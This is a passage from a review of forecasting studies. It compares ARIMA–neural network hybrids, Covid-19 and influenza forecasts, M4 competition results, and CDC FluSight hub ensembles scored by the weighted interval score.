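| Total production | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 2% better |

The hybrid beat the linear model on six of the nine series. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey report that a single model beat the hybrid on five, although the count is four by the printed averages, with furniture virtually tied. The hybrid's largest win over the better single model was about 2%, while three of its losses were between 9% and 32%.

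The researchers seem to have picked the best of the 256 designs by its error on the test months, but they chose the linear model's order by a penalised measure of fit. This would have favoured the networks, yet even the best hybrid design for retail was far worse than the plain autoregression.

#### What the residual plot showed

Taskaya-Temizel and Casey found from a plot of the network's predictions and the residuals that the predictions were less accurate than a constant zero. The predictions and residuals were somewhat correlated but diverged in the later months. The network's corrections were also large. For retail, the rise in squared error implies that their typical size was at least 470, if they were positively correlated with the residuals at all, compared with 552 for the linear model's own errors.

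Overfitting could easily have produced corrections this large. The network chosen for the retail data had 28 inputs and two hidden nodes, which normally means 61 weights. It had only about 56 training examples, because the researchers set aside 24 months and lost others to differencing and lags.

#### Lucky starts and weak linear models

The study also shows how much a result can depend on which training run a paper reports. The network alone beat the linear model on two of the nine series when Taskaya-Temizel and Casey averaged the 30 random starts, and on eight when they took the best start. A forecaster cannot know in advance which start will do best, so the average is the fairer figure.

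Zhang and Qi had earlier reported much better results for hybrids on the same series. For total production, their ARIMA model had an RMSE of 8.94 and their hybrid 0.85, an apparent improvement of 90%. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's autoregression, which used no neural network, also had an RMSE of 0.85. Zhang and Qi's hybrid beat this autoregression on five of the other eight series, but its scores came from its best training runs.

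In *Are ARIMA neural network hybrids better than single models?*, Taşkaya Temizel and Ahmad (2005) found that a hybrid with a simple autoregression as its linear part beat a more complex hybrid on economic and financial series. They too concluded that adding a nonlinear component can make forecasts worse.

### Covid-19 cases in five countries

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting of COVID-19 confirmed cases*, compared 20 models on daily cases in the United States, India, Brazil, Russia and Peru. Ten were single models, five were residual hybrids and five were averaging hybrids. The data ended on 15 September 2020, and the researchers held back the last 15 days in one test and the last 30 in another. The order of the models reversed between the two tests in several countries, including these two:

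| RMSE, daily cases | US, 15 days | US, 30 days | India, 15 days | India, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 7,187 | 12,370 | 8,142 | 17,756 |
| ETS | 8,319 | 11,930 | 15,431 | 14,874 |
| NNAR | 7,634 | 19,000 | 25,618 | 13,225 |
| Residual hybrid, ARIMA–NNAR | 5,978 | 12,584 | 7,762 | 17,580 |
| Averaging hybrid, ARIMA–ETS–NNAR | 7,013 | 11,484 | 15,941 | 15,615 |
| Best of the ten single models | 7,187 | 6,847 | 6,663 | 6,380 |

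In the US, the residual hybrid had the lowest RMSE of all 20 models over 15 days but was worse than plain ARIMA over 30. In India, NNAR was the worst of the three components in the shorter test and the best in the longer one. In both countries, the residual hybrid did better than the averaging hybrid over 15 days and worse over 30.

The averaging hybrid of ARIMA, ETS and NNAR beat its best component on RMSE in five of the ten tests, but on MAE in only two. We would expect RMSE to improve more often than MAE if averaging mainly evened out the sizes of the errors instead of cancelling errors of opposite sign. The residual hybrid of ARIMA and NNAR beat ARIMA in seven tests, but beat both ARIMA and a separate NNAR in only four.

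The best of the ten hybrids beat the best of the ten single models in three of the ten tests. If hybrids and single models were equally good, hybrids should have won about five. But nobody could have picked these winners beforehand. India was the only place where the same model came first among the single models in both tests, and that model was a neural network with a different design from NNAR.

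Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that no model did uniformly well, and their results support this. The cause of the reversals can't be determined from this design, because the 30-day forecast also started 15 days earlier. A model may have lost its lead because of the longer horizon or because mid-August was a harder date to forecast from. The study also has no naive forecast for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 20 models were worth using.

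### Ranks across 15 disease series

*Epicasting* compares 17 models on 15 series of influenza, dengue, malaria and hepatitis B, with horizons of 13, 26 and 52 weeks, or three, six and 12 months for monthly data. Its purpose is to promote a new model, EWNet, which uses wavelets to split a series into parts, forecasts each part with an autoregressive network and adds the results. The researchers tuned EWNet's number of inputs for each series and horizon on a separate validation period, but ran several of the other models with default settings.

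Because case numbers differ greatly between the diseases, the study ranks the models on each series and averages the ranks. A rank of 1 is best.

| Model | Average rank, RMSE | Average rank, MASE |
|---|---|---|
| EWNet | 3.25 | 2.98 |
| Residual hybrid, ARIMA–ordinary network | 7.39 | 7.67 |
| ETS | 7.64 | 7.44 |
| Residual hybrid, ARIMA–NNAR | 8.17 | 7.93 |
| Residual hybrid, ARIMA–wavelet ARIMA | 8.32 | 8.18 |
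| ARIMA | 8.35 | 7.89 |
| TBATS | 8.50 | 8.22 |
| NNAR | 9.07 | 9.00 |

The three residual hybrids were baselines here, although one of the researchers, Tanujit Chakraborty, had helped develop two of them for epidemic forecasting. All three ranked almost the same as ARIMA and ETS. The study's other two measures are less reliable because some published values are copying errors. For influenza in Australia, for instance, one network has an MAE of 145.7 and an RMSE of 76, but MAE can never exceed RMSE.

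In the published errors, the ARIMA–NNAR hybrid had a lower RMSE than ARIMA in 31 of the 45 combinations of series and horizon, but the median improvement was only 0.7%. At the extremes, the hybrid's error was about half of ARIMA's for dengue in the Philippines at the two shorter horizons, and nearly three times ARIMA's for influenza in Mexico at the one-year horizon.

#### Testing the ranks

The Friedman test checks whether the models' average ranks differ by more than chance would produce if all the models were equally good. It uses only the order of the models on each series. If it finds a difference, a second test must identify which models differ. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can do this by comparing two models at a time, and it accounts for the size of their differences. Alternatively, multiple comparison with the best puts an interval around each average rank and treats a model as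 significantly worse than the top model if its interval lies entirely above the top model's.

All these tests assume that the series are independent. The Friedman statistics in *Epicasting* match a calculation with 45 independent comparisons, although the study has only 15 series, each used at three horizons. With 17 models, two average ranks must differ by about 3.7 to be significantly different if there are 45 independent comparisons, and by about 6.4 if there are 15. EWNet's average rank on MASE is 4.5 better than that of ETS, which is significant with 45 comparisons but not with 15. The right threshold is probably between the two, since results for one series at different horizons are related but not identical.

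None of the residual hybrids comes close to a significant lead over ARIMA by either threshold. The hybrid with NNAR beat ARIMA on ten of the 15 series at the shortest horizon, and a fair coin has a 15% chance of landing heads at least ten times in 15 tosses.

### Adaptive weights in three US waves

If the best model changes during an epidemic, adaptive weights might do better than fixed ones. Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, tested this on daily US cases in three waves between June 2020 and October 2021. The ten models in their ensemble include ARIMA, simple exponential smoothing, Holt's linear method, growth curves and two models of disease transmission, but no neural network.

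The design follows much of the rolling-origin procedure. In one version, the researchers refitted every model to a moving 10-day window at six points in each wave and forecast 5 and 10 days ahead. In the other, the window grew from 30 to 80 days and they forecast 10 and 30 days ahead. This gives 12 settings, each averaged over six origins, with a naive forecast as a benchmark.

The adaptive weights come from algorithms for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to learn which slot machine pays best while still trying the others. The algorithms give more weight to component models that have recently done well but keep some weight on the rest. Some versions average the components' forecasts. Others pick one component at random for each day of each simulated path, using the weights as probabilities.

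| Averages over 12 settings | WIS | RMSE | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adaptive method by WIS (random choice) | 24,439 | 42,718 | 90.8% |
| Inverse-WIS weights | 24,915 | 40,029 | 75.8% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 25,152 | 37,794 | 52.6% |
| Equal weights | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76.3% |
| Naive forecast | 26,450 | 42,088 | 73.9% |

The best adaptive method was about 4% better than equal weights on the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, but about 4% worse on RMSE, where it was also slightly worse than the naive forecast. Its WIS advantage came mainly from wider intervals, which contained more of the outcomes. Simple exponential smoothing had by far the lowest RMSE, but its intervals were much too narrow.

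One of the single models had the lowest RMSE in eight of the 12 settings and the lowest WIS in nine, but again a forecaster would have needed to know which one to choose. Simple exponential smoothing did best in most of the settings with ten-day windows, perhaps because ten noisy daily counts are too few to estimate a trend.

The choice of adaptive method matters less than these averages suggest. When Karami and colleagues varied the learning rate of one algorithm, its WIS ranged from 24,008 to 25,447, a range wider than the gap between the best adaptive method and equal weights. Their main results use the settings they chose beforehand, not the ones that performed best, which makes those results more credible.

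The weights also depend on how well each model fitted its calibration window, not on how accurate its earlier forecasts were. Karami and colleagues explain that ten-day windows were too short to divide further. Weights based on fit can favour models that forecast poorly, so the study is a limited test of adaptive weighting.

### The effect of horizon and epidemic phase

These studies give conflicting results on whether combining models helps more at short or long horizons. In the five-country study, the best hybrid beat the best single model in three of five tests over 15 days and in none over 30 days. In the US waves, combinations had the lowest RMSE in all three settings with a 30-day horizon, but in only one of the nine with shorter horizons. One likely reason is that the five-country study used one forecast date per test, so one of ten single models could easily win by luck. The US study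 averaged over six forecast dates, which favours forecasts that are rarely very bad.

The 15-day and 30-day results for residual hybrids fit the expectation that the network's correction becomes less reliable as the horizon grows. Over 15 days, adding the network to ARIMA lowered the RMSE in four countries and raised it in Brazil, with changes of between 5% and 28%. Over 30 days, it lowered the RMSE by at most about 2% and raised it by 6% in Peru.

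The 15 disease series show a different pattern over much longer horizons. The table counts how often each of three models had a lower RMSE than the other two.

| Horizon | ARIMA | NNAR | Residual hybrid, ARIMA–NNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks or 3 months | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 26 weeks or 6 months | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 52 weeks or 12 months | 5 | 2 | 8 |

NNAR was usually the best of the three models at the shortest horizon and rarely the best at the longest. The hybrid was best eight times at each of the longer horizons, more than the five expected if the models were equally good. Many of these wins came from series on which NNAR did badly and the hybrid's error was slightly lower than ARIMA's.

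The phase of the epidemic can matter more than the type of model. In the five-country study, ARFIMA, a variant of ARIMA that tends to forecast a return towards the past average, was the best single model over 30 days in the US and Peru, where cases were falling. In India, where cases were still rising, it was the worst of all 20 models, with an RMSE more than six times that of the best. A researcher who had tested only US data would have recommended a model that performed so poorly in India during the same month.

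Karami and colleagues' forecast dates cover growth, peak and decline, but their main results average over the six dates in each setting. These averages can't show whether a combination that did well over a whole wave also did well at its peak, when a hospital would most need an accurate forecast.

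## Forecasting competitions with thousands of series

The disease comparisons described so far cover at most 15 series, and the researchers already had the test data when they chose and tuned their models. Forecasting competitions avoid both problems. The organisers publish the first part of each series, keep the rest secret and score the entries after the deadline. The best-known are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis started in 1982. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, entrants in the fourth, M4, had from 1 January to 31 May 2018 to forecast 100,000 series, and the organisers released the outcomes on 4 July. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes ten predictions about the results that the organisers registered two and a half months before the competition ended.

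Luck matters much less with thousands of series. If ten hybrids were all exactly as good as ARIMA, the best of them would look about 16% better by chance in a one-year test on one monthly series, but only about 0.5% better on 1,000 independent series. Competition series aren't fully independent, since one recession can affect many of them, but they still provide far more information than a single outbreak.

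However, few of the series behave like epidemics. Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020) report in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* that the M4 data come mainly from economics, finance, demographics and industry. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the total, and the rest include 4,227 daily and 359 weekly series. Sales or employment figures rarely double in a week and then collapse. The organisers also left out series with many zeros, which are common at the start of an outbreak. Entrants forecast each series only once, so the results cannot show how a method performs as a wave grows, peaks and declines.

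### Hindsight and advance choice in the M3 data

Hibon and Evgeniou (2005), in *To combine or not to combine*, compared single forecasting methods with combinations on the 3,003 series of the previous competition, M3. When both were picked in hindsight, the best single forecasts were as accurate as the best combinations, on average across the series.

Hibon and Evgeniou also found that a forecaster who has to choose a method in advance should choose a combination. They proposed a simple selection rule and applied it to single methods and to combinations. The selected combinations were significantly more accurate than the selected single methods, and their accuracy varied less. Hibon and Evgeniou concluded that the advantage of combining is lower risk, because the best possible combinations are no better than the best possible single forecasts.

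Both answers can be true. Suppose that at every hospital one model misses by 8 patients and another by 16, but which model is better differs between hospitals, and the average of the two forecasts misses by 11 everywhere. In hindsight, the better model at each hospital beats the combination, with an error of 8. But a planner who picks the right model only half the time has an average error of 12, which is worse than the combination's. Picking a single model has a lower average error only if the planner is right more than 62.5% of the time.

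Averages over a whole competition are a slightly different test, because they compare a combination with one fixed method used on every series. On the M3 data, an equal average of R's automatic ETS and ARIMA forecasts had a symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) of 12.77%, compared with 13.07% for ETS and 13.57% for ARIMA. The average therefore beat ETS, the better of its two components, by about 2% on sMAPE. It was also about 2% better on MASE, but level with ETS on ordinary MAPE (17.68% against 17.69%).

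### How the methods placed in M4

sMAPE divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Forecasts of half the true number and double it both have an error of 67%, so sMAPE lacks MAPE's strong preference for low forecasts. M4 ranked entries by the overall weighted average (OWA), which divides an entry's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive 2, a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, and averages the two ratios. An OWA below 1 means the entry beat Naive 2.

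Comb, an equal average of simple exponential smoothing, Holt's linear method and the damped trend method, was a harder benchmark. Its OWA was about 0.898, and only 16 or 17 entries beat it (sources differ). The table lists the top eight entries and the improvements over Comb that Agathangelou and colleagues report.

| Place | Method | Reduction in sMAPE | Reduction in OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exponential smoothing and a neural network in one model | 9.4% | 8.6% |
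| 2 | Combination with weights learned from other series | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | Weighted combination of statistical models | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| 4 | Combination of statistical and machine learning methods | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 5 | Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, cross-validated weights | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| 6 | Median of four statistical models | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| 7 | Averaging hybrid from forecastHybrid | 4.3% | 4.2% |
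| 8 | Statistical method that is not a combination | 4.5% | 4.1% |

*The M4 Competition*, the organisers' results paper, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. All six pure machine learning entries were less accurate than Comb, and five were less accurate than Naive 2.

These results are strong evidence for combining models, but much weaker evidence for any particular way of weighting them. The runner-up, described in *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), used a separate model, trained on a large collection of series, to set the weights from each series' features. Its OWA was only about 1% lower than that of the sixth-place entry, a plain median. The entry described in *GROEC* (Fiorucci and Louzada, 2020) used cross-validated weights and finished between the two. These entries also combined different models,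 so the weights may not explain even these small gaps.

The choice of models to combine seems to have mattered more. The third-placed team reports in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018) that this choice had a major effect on accuracy, "sometimes in an unexpected way". Adding a weak model could improve the forecasts, and the default set was never the best. Disease researchers who combine ARIMA, ETS and NNAR because those are the usual three may therefore be missing a better set.

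Exact rankings matter less than the broad pattern. The entry in *A combination-based forecasting method for the M4-competition* came fourth on OWA but second on sMAPE. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) reports that Egrioglu and Fildes criticized the ranking for using averages of highly skewed errors, which a few very bad forecasts can dominate, and argued that medians would be more reliable. They also saw little value in an overall ranking because different methods did best on different kinds of series.

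Agathangelou and colleagues reran the ten best entries and plotted their errors on the four hardest series at each frequency. On most of these daily, monthly, quarterly and yearly series, the ten entries had nearly identical errors, so averaging their forecasts would have helped little. Averaging would also help little at an epidemic peak that every model overshoots.

### A median of four simple models

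*A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes the sixth-placed entry, one of the closest to the averaging hybrids in disease papers. Its forecast for each series was the median of the forecasts from four models: ETS, ARIMA, a version of the Theta model, and complex exponential smoothing, a relative of ETS that allows nonlinear trends. Petropoulos and Svetunkov fitted all four with standard R functions and default settings.

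With four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two. If the models forecast 900, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,800 patients, the median is 1,025 and the mean is 1,188, so the median limits the damage from one model that fails. However, the median's error can exceed the models' average error, which an equal average's error never does. If one model is exactly right and the other three are too high by 10 patients, the median is too high by 10, while the models' average error is 7.5.

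Petropoulos and Svetunkov published errors for both the median and its components, which allows all three comparisons that matter for a hybrid. The table shows how much higher the components' errors were than the median's across all 100,000 series.

| | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Worst component (complex exponential smoothing) | 8.5% higher | 9.6% higher |
| Average of the four components | 6.2% higher | 6.8% higher |
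| Best component (Theta) | 2.6% higher | 3.3% higher |

The median beat its best component, but by less than half the margin by which it beat the average component. The best component varied with the type of data. In the next table, a negative figure means that the single model beat the median.

| Series | Best component, sMAPE | Its extra error | Best component, MASE | Its extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
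| Yearly | Theta | 0.1% | Theta | −0.2% |
| Quarterly | Theta | 3.0% | ETS | 3.8% |
| Monthly | Theta | 3.6% | ARIMA | 2.0% |
| Weekly | ARIMA | 0.7% | ARIMA | 5.8% |
| Daily | Complex smoothing | 2.1% | Complex smoothing | 0.4% |
| Hourly | ARIMA | 4.3% | ARIMA | −3.9% |

The median was less accurate than its best component in only two of these 12 comparisons. A forecaster who used Theta for everything because of its overall record would have had errors about 15% higher than the median's on weekly data. On daily data, the type most common in hospital forecasting, the median improved on its best component by 2.1% on one measure and 0.4% on the other.

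These figures are averages over hundreds or thousands of series, so they do not show how often the median beat all four component models on an individual series. They also provide no evidence about NNAR, since none of the four is a neural network.

Combining forecasts with the median instead of the mean made almost no difference overall. The mean's sMAPE was 0.3% higher and its MASE was the same. But the mean's sMAPE was 16% higher on hourly data, where complex exponential smoothing failed badly, with an sMAPE more than double the median's. This is a reason to consider the median for hybrids that include NNAR, which can also fail badly when series are short.

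### Shaub's entry with forecastHybrid

David Shaub, one of the developers of the forecastHybrid package, used it to build the combinations he entered in M4. They finished seventh overall and third on the 23,000 yearly series. *Fast and accurate yearly time series forecasting with forecast combinations* (Shaub, 2020) analyses the component models and suggests that the combinations did well by avoiding poor forecasts rather than by beating the best individual models. This fits Hibon and Evgeniou's conclusion that combining mainly reduces risk.

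The entry ranked just below Shaub's, by Legaki and Koutsouri, used a single statistical method. Its OWA was about 0.1% higher than Shaub's, but its sMAPE was slightly lower. A well-designed single method could therefore match a forecastHybrid combination, even across 100,000 series. The yearly result also comes from a task very different from hospital planning. The yearly series have no seasonal pattern, some have only 13 observations, and entrants had to forecast six years ahead.

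### Smyl's winning model

The winner also combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, but it is neither an averaging hybrid nor a residual one. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, explains how the two parts form a single model. Exponential smoothing tracks each series' level and seasonal pattern but has no trend. The model divides recent values by the level and the seasonal factors, takes logarithms, and passes the results to an LSTM network, which forecasts the trend. For a series without a seasonal pattern, the forecast is

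$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t \, e^{\,n_h}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the latest level and $n_h$ is the network's output for $h$ steps ahead. If the level is 500 patients and the output is 0.1, the forecast is about 553. Training adjusts the smoothing coefficients and the network's weights together to reduce the final forecast error. In a residual hybrid, by contrast, the linear model is already fixed when the network's training begins. Each series has its own smoothing coefficients, but many series share the same network.

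This design solves two problems of residual hybrids. The network's correction grows in proportion to the count, and the network forecasts all horizons at once instead of feeding its own predictions back in as inputs. But the network needs many series to learn from, and a hospital may have only one.

Smyl's win provides very little support for hybrids of ARIMA and small neural networks. Other features of the entry also contributed, including averaging forecasts from several training runs and from the last few stages of each run, and a penalty that kept the level smooth. Smyl thought it conceivable that the entry would not have won without that penalty. The method also did less well on daily and weekly series, the kinds most similar to epidemic data. Smyl first attributed this partly to having concentrated on the three largest groups, but later work confirmed a real weakness. Making the smoothing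 coefficients adjust faster during training then brought the method up to the level of the best benchmarks on those data. The simple median had come second on the weekly series.

### Since M4

The poor results of pure machine learning in M4 are now out of date. *N-BEATS* (2019), a purely neural model, reached an OWA of 0.795 on the M4 data, compared with 0.821 for Smyl's entry and 0.838 for the runner-up. Its lead over Smyl was larger than Smyl's lead over second place. The outcomes were already public, so it was not a blind entry. Still, it clearly showed that a neural network could forecast well without exponential smoothing when it had thousands of series to learn from.

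Pretrained time series models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, are large networks trained on a huge collection of series. They can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. That could be a major advantage in an epidemic, when a hospital may have only a few weeks of data, far too little to estimate NNAR's weights. M4 came before these models, so its results cannot show whether a hybrid of ARIMA, ETS and NNAR is still competitive with them.

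Pretrained models are harder to test fairly on epidemics than hybrids are, because they may have been trained on the M4 series or the Covid-19 counts of 2020. Their errors on those data would then be partly errors of fit rather than of forecasting. A fair test would need outbreaks that began after the training data ended. It should also include a strong combination, such as Petropoulos and Svetunkov's median, because ARIMA alone is a weak benchmark. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) recall in *The M4 competition* that ARIMA was slightly less accurate than Naive 2 in a 1979 study by Makridakis and Hibon.

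## Real-time forecasts collected by public health agencies

Public health agencies use forecast hubs to collect weekly forecasts of the same counts from many teams and combine them into one forecast, called the hub ensemble. Teams forecast outcomes that have not happened yet, whereas the organisers of the M4 competition already held the outcomes, so nobody can tune a model to the test data. The teams also work with the same incomplete counts as a hospital planner. Hub ensembles have been much more accurate than the typical model submitted to them, but in each of three influenza seasons with published rankings, at least one team's model beat the ensemble.

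### How a forecast hub works

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting project called FluSight nearly every season since 2013–14. In April 2020, it launched the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022, the hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

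FluSight followed this weekly routine in 2023–24:

1. On Wednesday, CDC released hospital admissions up to the previous Saturday.
2. Teams submitted forecasts for each state that day, covering the current week and the next three.
3. The hub combined the eligible forecasts into an ensemble.
4. The hub archived every forecast and scored it later against the revised counts.

A forecast labelled "three weeks ahead" was therefore for a week ending four weeks after the last available data.

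Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles instead of a single number. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile, for instance, nine times out of ten. The hub also produces a baseline, a naive forecast whose range depends on how much the count changed from week to week in the past.

### The weighted interval score

The hubs compare forecasts by the weighted interval score (WIS). If a forecast gives the quantiles $q_1, \dots, q_K$ for the probabilities $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ and the outcome is $y$, then

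$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} 2\big[\alpha_k \max(y-q_k,\,0) + (1-\alpha_k)\max(q_k-y,\,0)\big]$$

The quantile score for a median forecast is the absolute error. For the 90% quantile, the score rises by 1.8 for each patient by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and by 0.2 for each patient by which it falls short, because the outcome should rarely exceed that quantile. If three models each forecast a median of 100 admissions and the outcome is 120, the score for each median is 20.

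| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95 | 100 | 105 | 17.3 |
| Moderate | 80 | 100 | 130 | 10.0 |
| Very wide | 20 | 100 | 250 | 22.0 |

All three forecasts have an absolute error of 20, but the moderate one has the best score because its range contains the outcome without being much wider than necessary. A forecaster who gave 100 for every quantile would have a WIS of 20, the same as the absolute error.

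Evaluations usually report a relative WIS, which compares each pair of models only on the forecasts that both submitted, so a team cannot gain an advantage by skipping difficult weeks. The baseline has a relative WIS of 1, so a value of 0.8 means a score 20% lower.

Like MAE, the WIS is convex, so the guarantee for equal averages holds when a hub averages the models' quantiles, but not when it takes their median.

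### How a hub ensemble differs from a three-model hybrid

A hub ensemble combines many models that use different methods and data, including models of disease transmission, statistical models and machine learning. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 28 models of US Covid-19 deaths. Of these, 24 used reported cases as an input, ten used hospital data and nine used data on people's movements. Cases tend to rise before deaths do, so the models that used them had an early warning that ARIMA, ETS and NNAR cannot get from past deaths alone. Such differences should make the models' errors less alike.

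The hubs also usually take the median of each quantile across models. A few extreme forecasts barely change the median when there are 20 models. But if there are only three, and ARIMA forecasts 900 patients, ETS 1,000 and NNAR 1,250, the median is the ETS forecast and no errors cancel. Evidence from the hubs therefore supports combining many diverse forecasts more strongly than averaging three models fitted to the same past counts.

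### The ensemble against the typical model and the best model

Cramer and colleagues covered 79 weeks of forecasts, from April 2020 to October 2021. Mathis and colleagues (2024) scored two seasons of influenza admission forecasts in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, and Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) published scores for the next season in *Flusion*. Their tables let readers compare the ensemble with both the median team model and the best one.

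| Relative WIS | Team models | Hub ensemble | Median team model | Best team model | Ensemble's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 26 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1st |
| Influenza, 2021–22 | 21 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 2nd |
| Influenza, 2022–23 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 5th |
| Influenza, 2023–24 | 28 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 2nd |

The ensemble beat the median team model every time, by 8% to 32%. It beat the best model only for Covid-19 deaths, by 3%. In the influenza seasons, its score was 11% to 26% higher (worse) than the best model's.

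#### Covid-19 deaths

The ensemble performed consistently. It ranked in the top half of the models for more than 75% of its forecasts, which no other model did, though it made the best forecast less often than any other model. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location, with improvements ranging from about 10% in Vermont to about 60% in New York and New Jersey.

It led on average, but other models could beat it in difficult weeks. Nine of the 26 other models made better one-week-ahead forecasts in early January 2021, and 15 made better four-week-ahead forecasts of one week in December 2020.

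Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The naive baseline's error grew even faster, and the number of models that beat it rose from 11 at one week to 19 at four. A forecasting model may therefore be most useful to a planner at longer horizons, even though its own errors are larger there.

#### Influenza in 2021–22 and 2022–23

In 2021–22, five of the teams' 21 models beat the baseline, which repeats last week's count with a reasonable range around it. In 2022–23, 11 of 16 did. If the hub ensemble is also counted, and the baseline is included in the totals, the figures are six of 23 and 12 of 18.

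CMU-TimeSeries, a basic quantile autoregression from Carnegie Mellon University, was the only model that beat the ensemble in both seasons. It was the best model in 2021–22, and a health agency that therefore chose it for 2022–23 would have had a relative WIS of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for the ensemble. The second-best team model of 2021–22 also beat the ensemble in 2022–23. These results go against the M3 competition's finding that choosing a single method in advance is worse than choosing a combination, though two seasons are very little evidence. The best model of 2022–23 would have been hard to choose in advance, since it had been slightly worse than the baseline the season before.

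Mathis and colleagues label 13 of the 37 team entries in the two seasons as ensembles, including random forests, which average many decision trees. Six of the 13 ensembles (46%) beat the baseline, as did ten of the other 24 entries (42%).

The forecast most similar to the averaging hybrids in disease papers was the University of Massachusetts "trends ensemble", an average of 16 variations on the naive forecast, some of which continue the recent trend. It used only past admissions. Its relative WIS was 0.85, 0.80 and 0.91 in the three seasons, better than the baseline but worse than the hub ensemble each time. The absolute error of its central forecast was 8% below the baseline's in the first season and only 1% below in the next two, so most of its advantage came from better ranges. A planner who used only the central forecast would have gained little over repeating last week's count.

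#### Influenza since 2023, and Europe

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored forecasts on a logarithmic scale and found that the ensemble beat 27 of 28 team models, all except Flusion. The ranking was nearly the same on the natural scale, where one other model tied with the ensemble.

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports 2024–25 scores for the ensemble and the baseline but not for individual teams. The ensemble's WIS for states and territories was about 40% below the baseline's, compared with about 26% in each of the two earlier seasons. The 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes, so the ensemble's larger gain may partly reflect how badly a naive forecast does when counts change quickly.

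There is less evidence for 2025–26. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared the FluSight ensemble with the betting site Polymarket on 16 weekly influenza outcomes between January and May 2026. The ensemble did better on all three scores they used. The mixture of the two that would have done best in hindsight gave the market no weight on two scores and 18% on the third, where the improvement was less than 1%. Choosing the weight in hindsight should have favoured the market, so the ensemble probably lost nothing by leaving it out. They did not rank the ensemble against the individual FluSight models, so the study cannot show whether it beat the best of them.

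The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched the RespiCast forecasting hub in 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers two winters of forecasts for influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. The ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds. Its forecast ranges were somewhat too narrow, and it did relatively worse in some weeks, probably because of fewer submissions, noisier data, reporting delays and changes in the epidemic. This is a better result than FluSight's, but it may not carry over to hospital admissions because the indicators cover illnesses seen in primary care.

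### Forecasts at turning points

Hub ensembles do worst when the epidemic is changing fastest. Cramer and colleagues found that, over several waves of Covid-19, models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in Florida and North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan the intervals contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

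Influenza forecasts failed more badly in the autumn of 2022, when admissions rose sharply to an early December peak. In the ensemble's worst week that season, its 95% intervals contained only 29% of state outcomes one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead. The only model whose intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes from October to January relied on human judgment, and it submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the main ranking. CDC reported that in the next season the ensemble's 50% interval missed both the November rise and the January fall.

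Combining forecasts can itself hide a peak. Suppose three models each forecast a peak of 1,000 admissions in one of the next three weeks and 600 admissions in the other two, but each puts the peak in a different week. The median forecast is then 600 in every week, and the mean is 733. Neither combination shows a peak, although every model's forecast does. Mathis and colleagues similarly observe that ensembles tend to forecast too little activity during steep increases, especially when the models' forecasts of the peak's timing are uncertain.

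However, choosing a model only by its record at peaks would be a mistake. Cramer and colleagues warn that such a test may reward models that regularly forecast extreme changes, even when none occur. A hospital using such a model would have to respond to many false alarms.

### Trained weights and the plain median

Since some teams forecast consistently better than others, the hubs have tested "trained" ensembles, which give more weight to models with better recent scores. Ray, Brooks and colleagues reported in April 2021 that training modestly improved forecasts of Covid-19 deaths. For cases, the benefit was small and unclear. The trained ensemble was more accurate than simpler methods in November 2020 but less accurate in January 2021, when national cases peaked.

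They kept the plain median as the official forecast even though trained averages scored better on average for deaths, partly because the median was more resistant to bad data. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large batch of old deaths in a single week. About a third of the submitted forecasts then predicted far more deaths than the state had ever reported. The median ensemble stayed reasonable, but a trained average that gave these forecasts even a small weight did not. Weighting models by their past accuracy gives little protection, because even a generally reliable model can make such a mistake.

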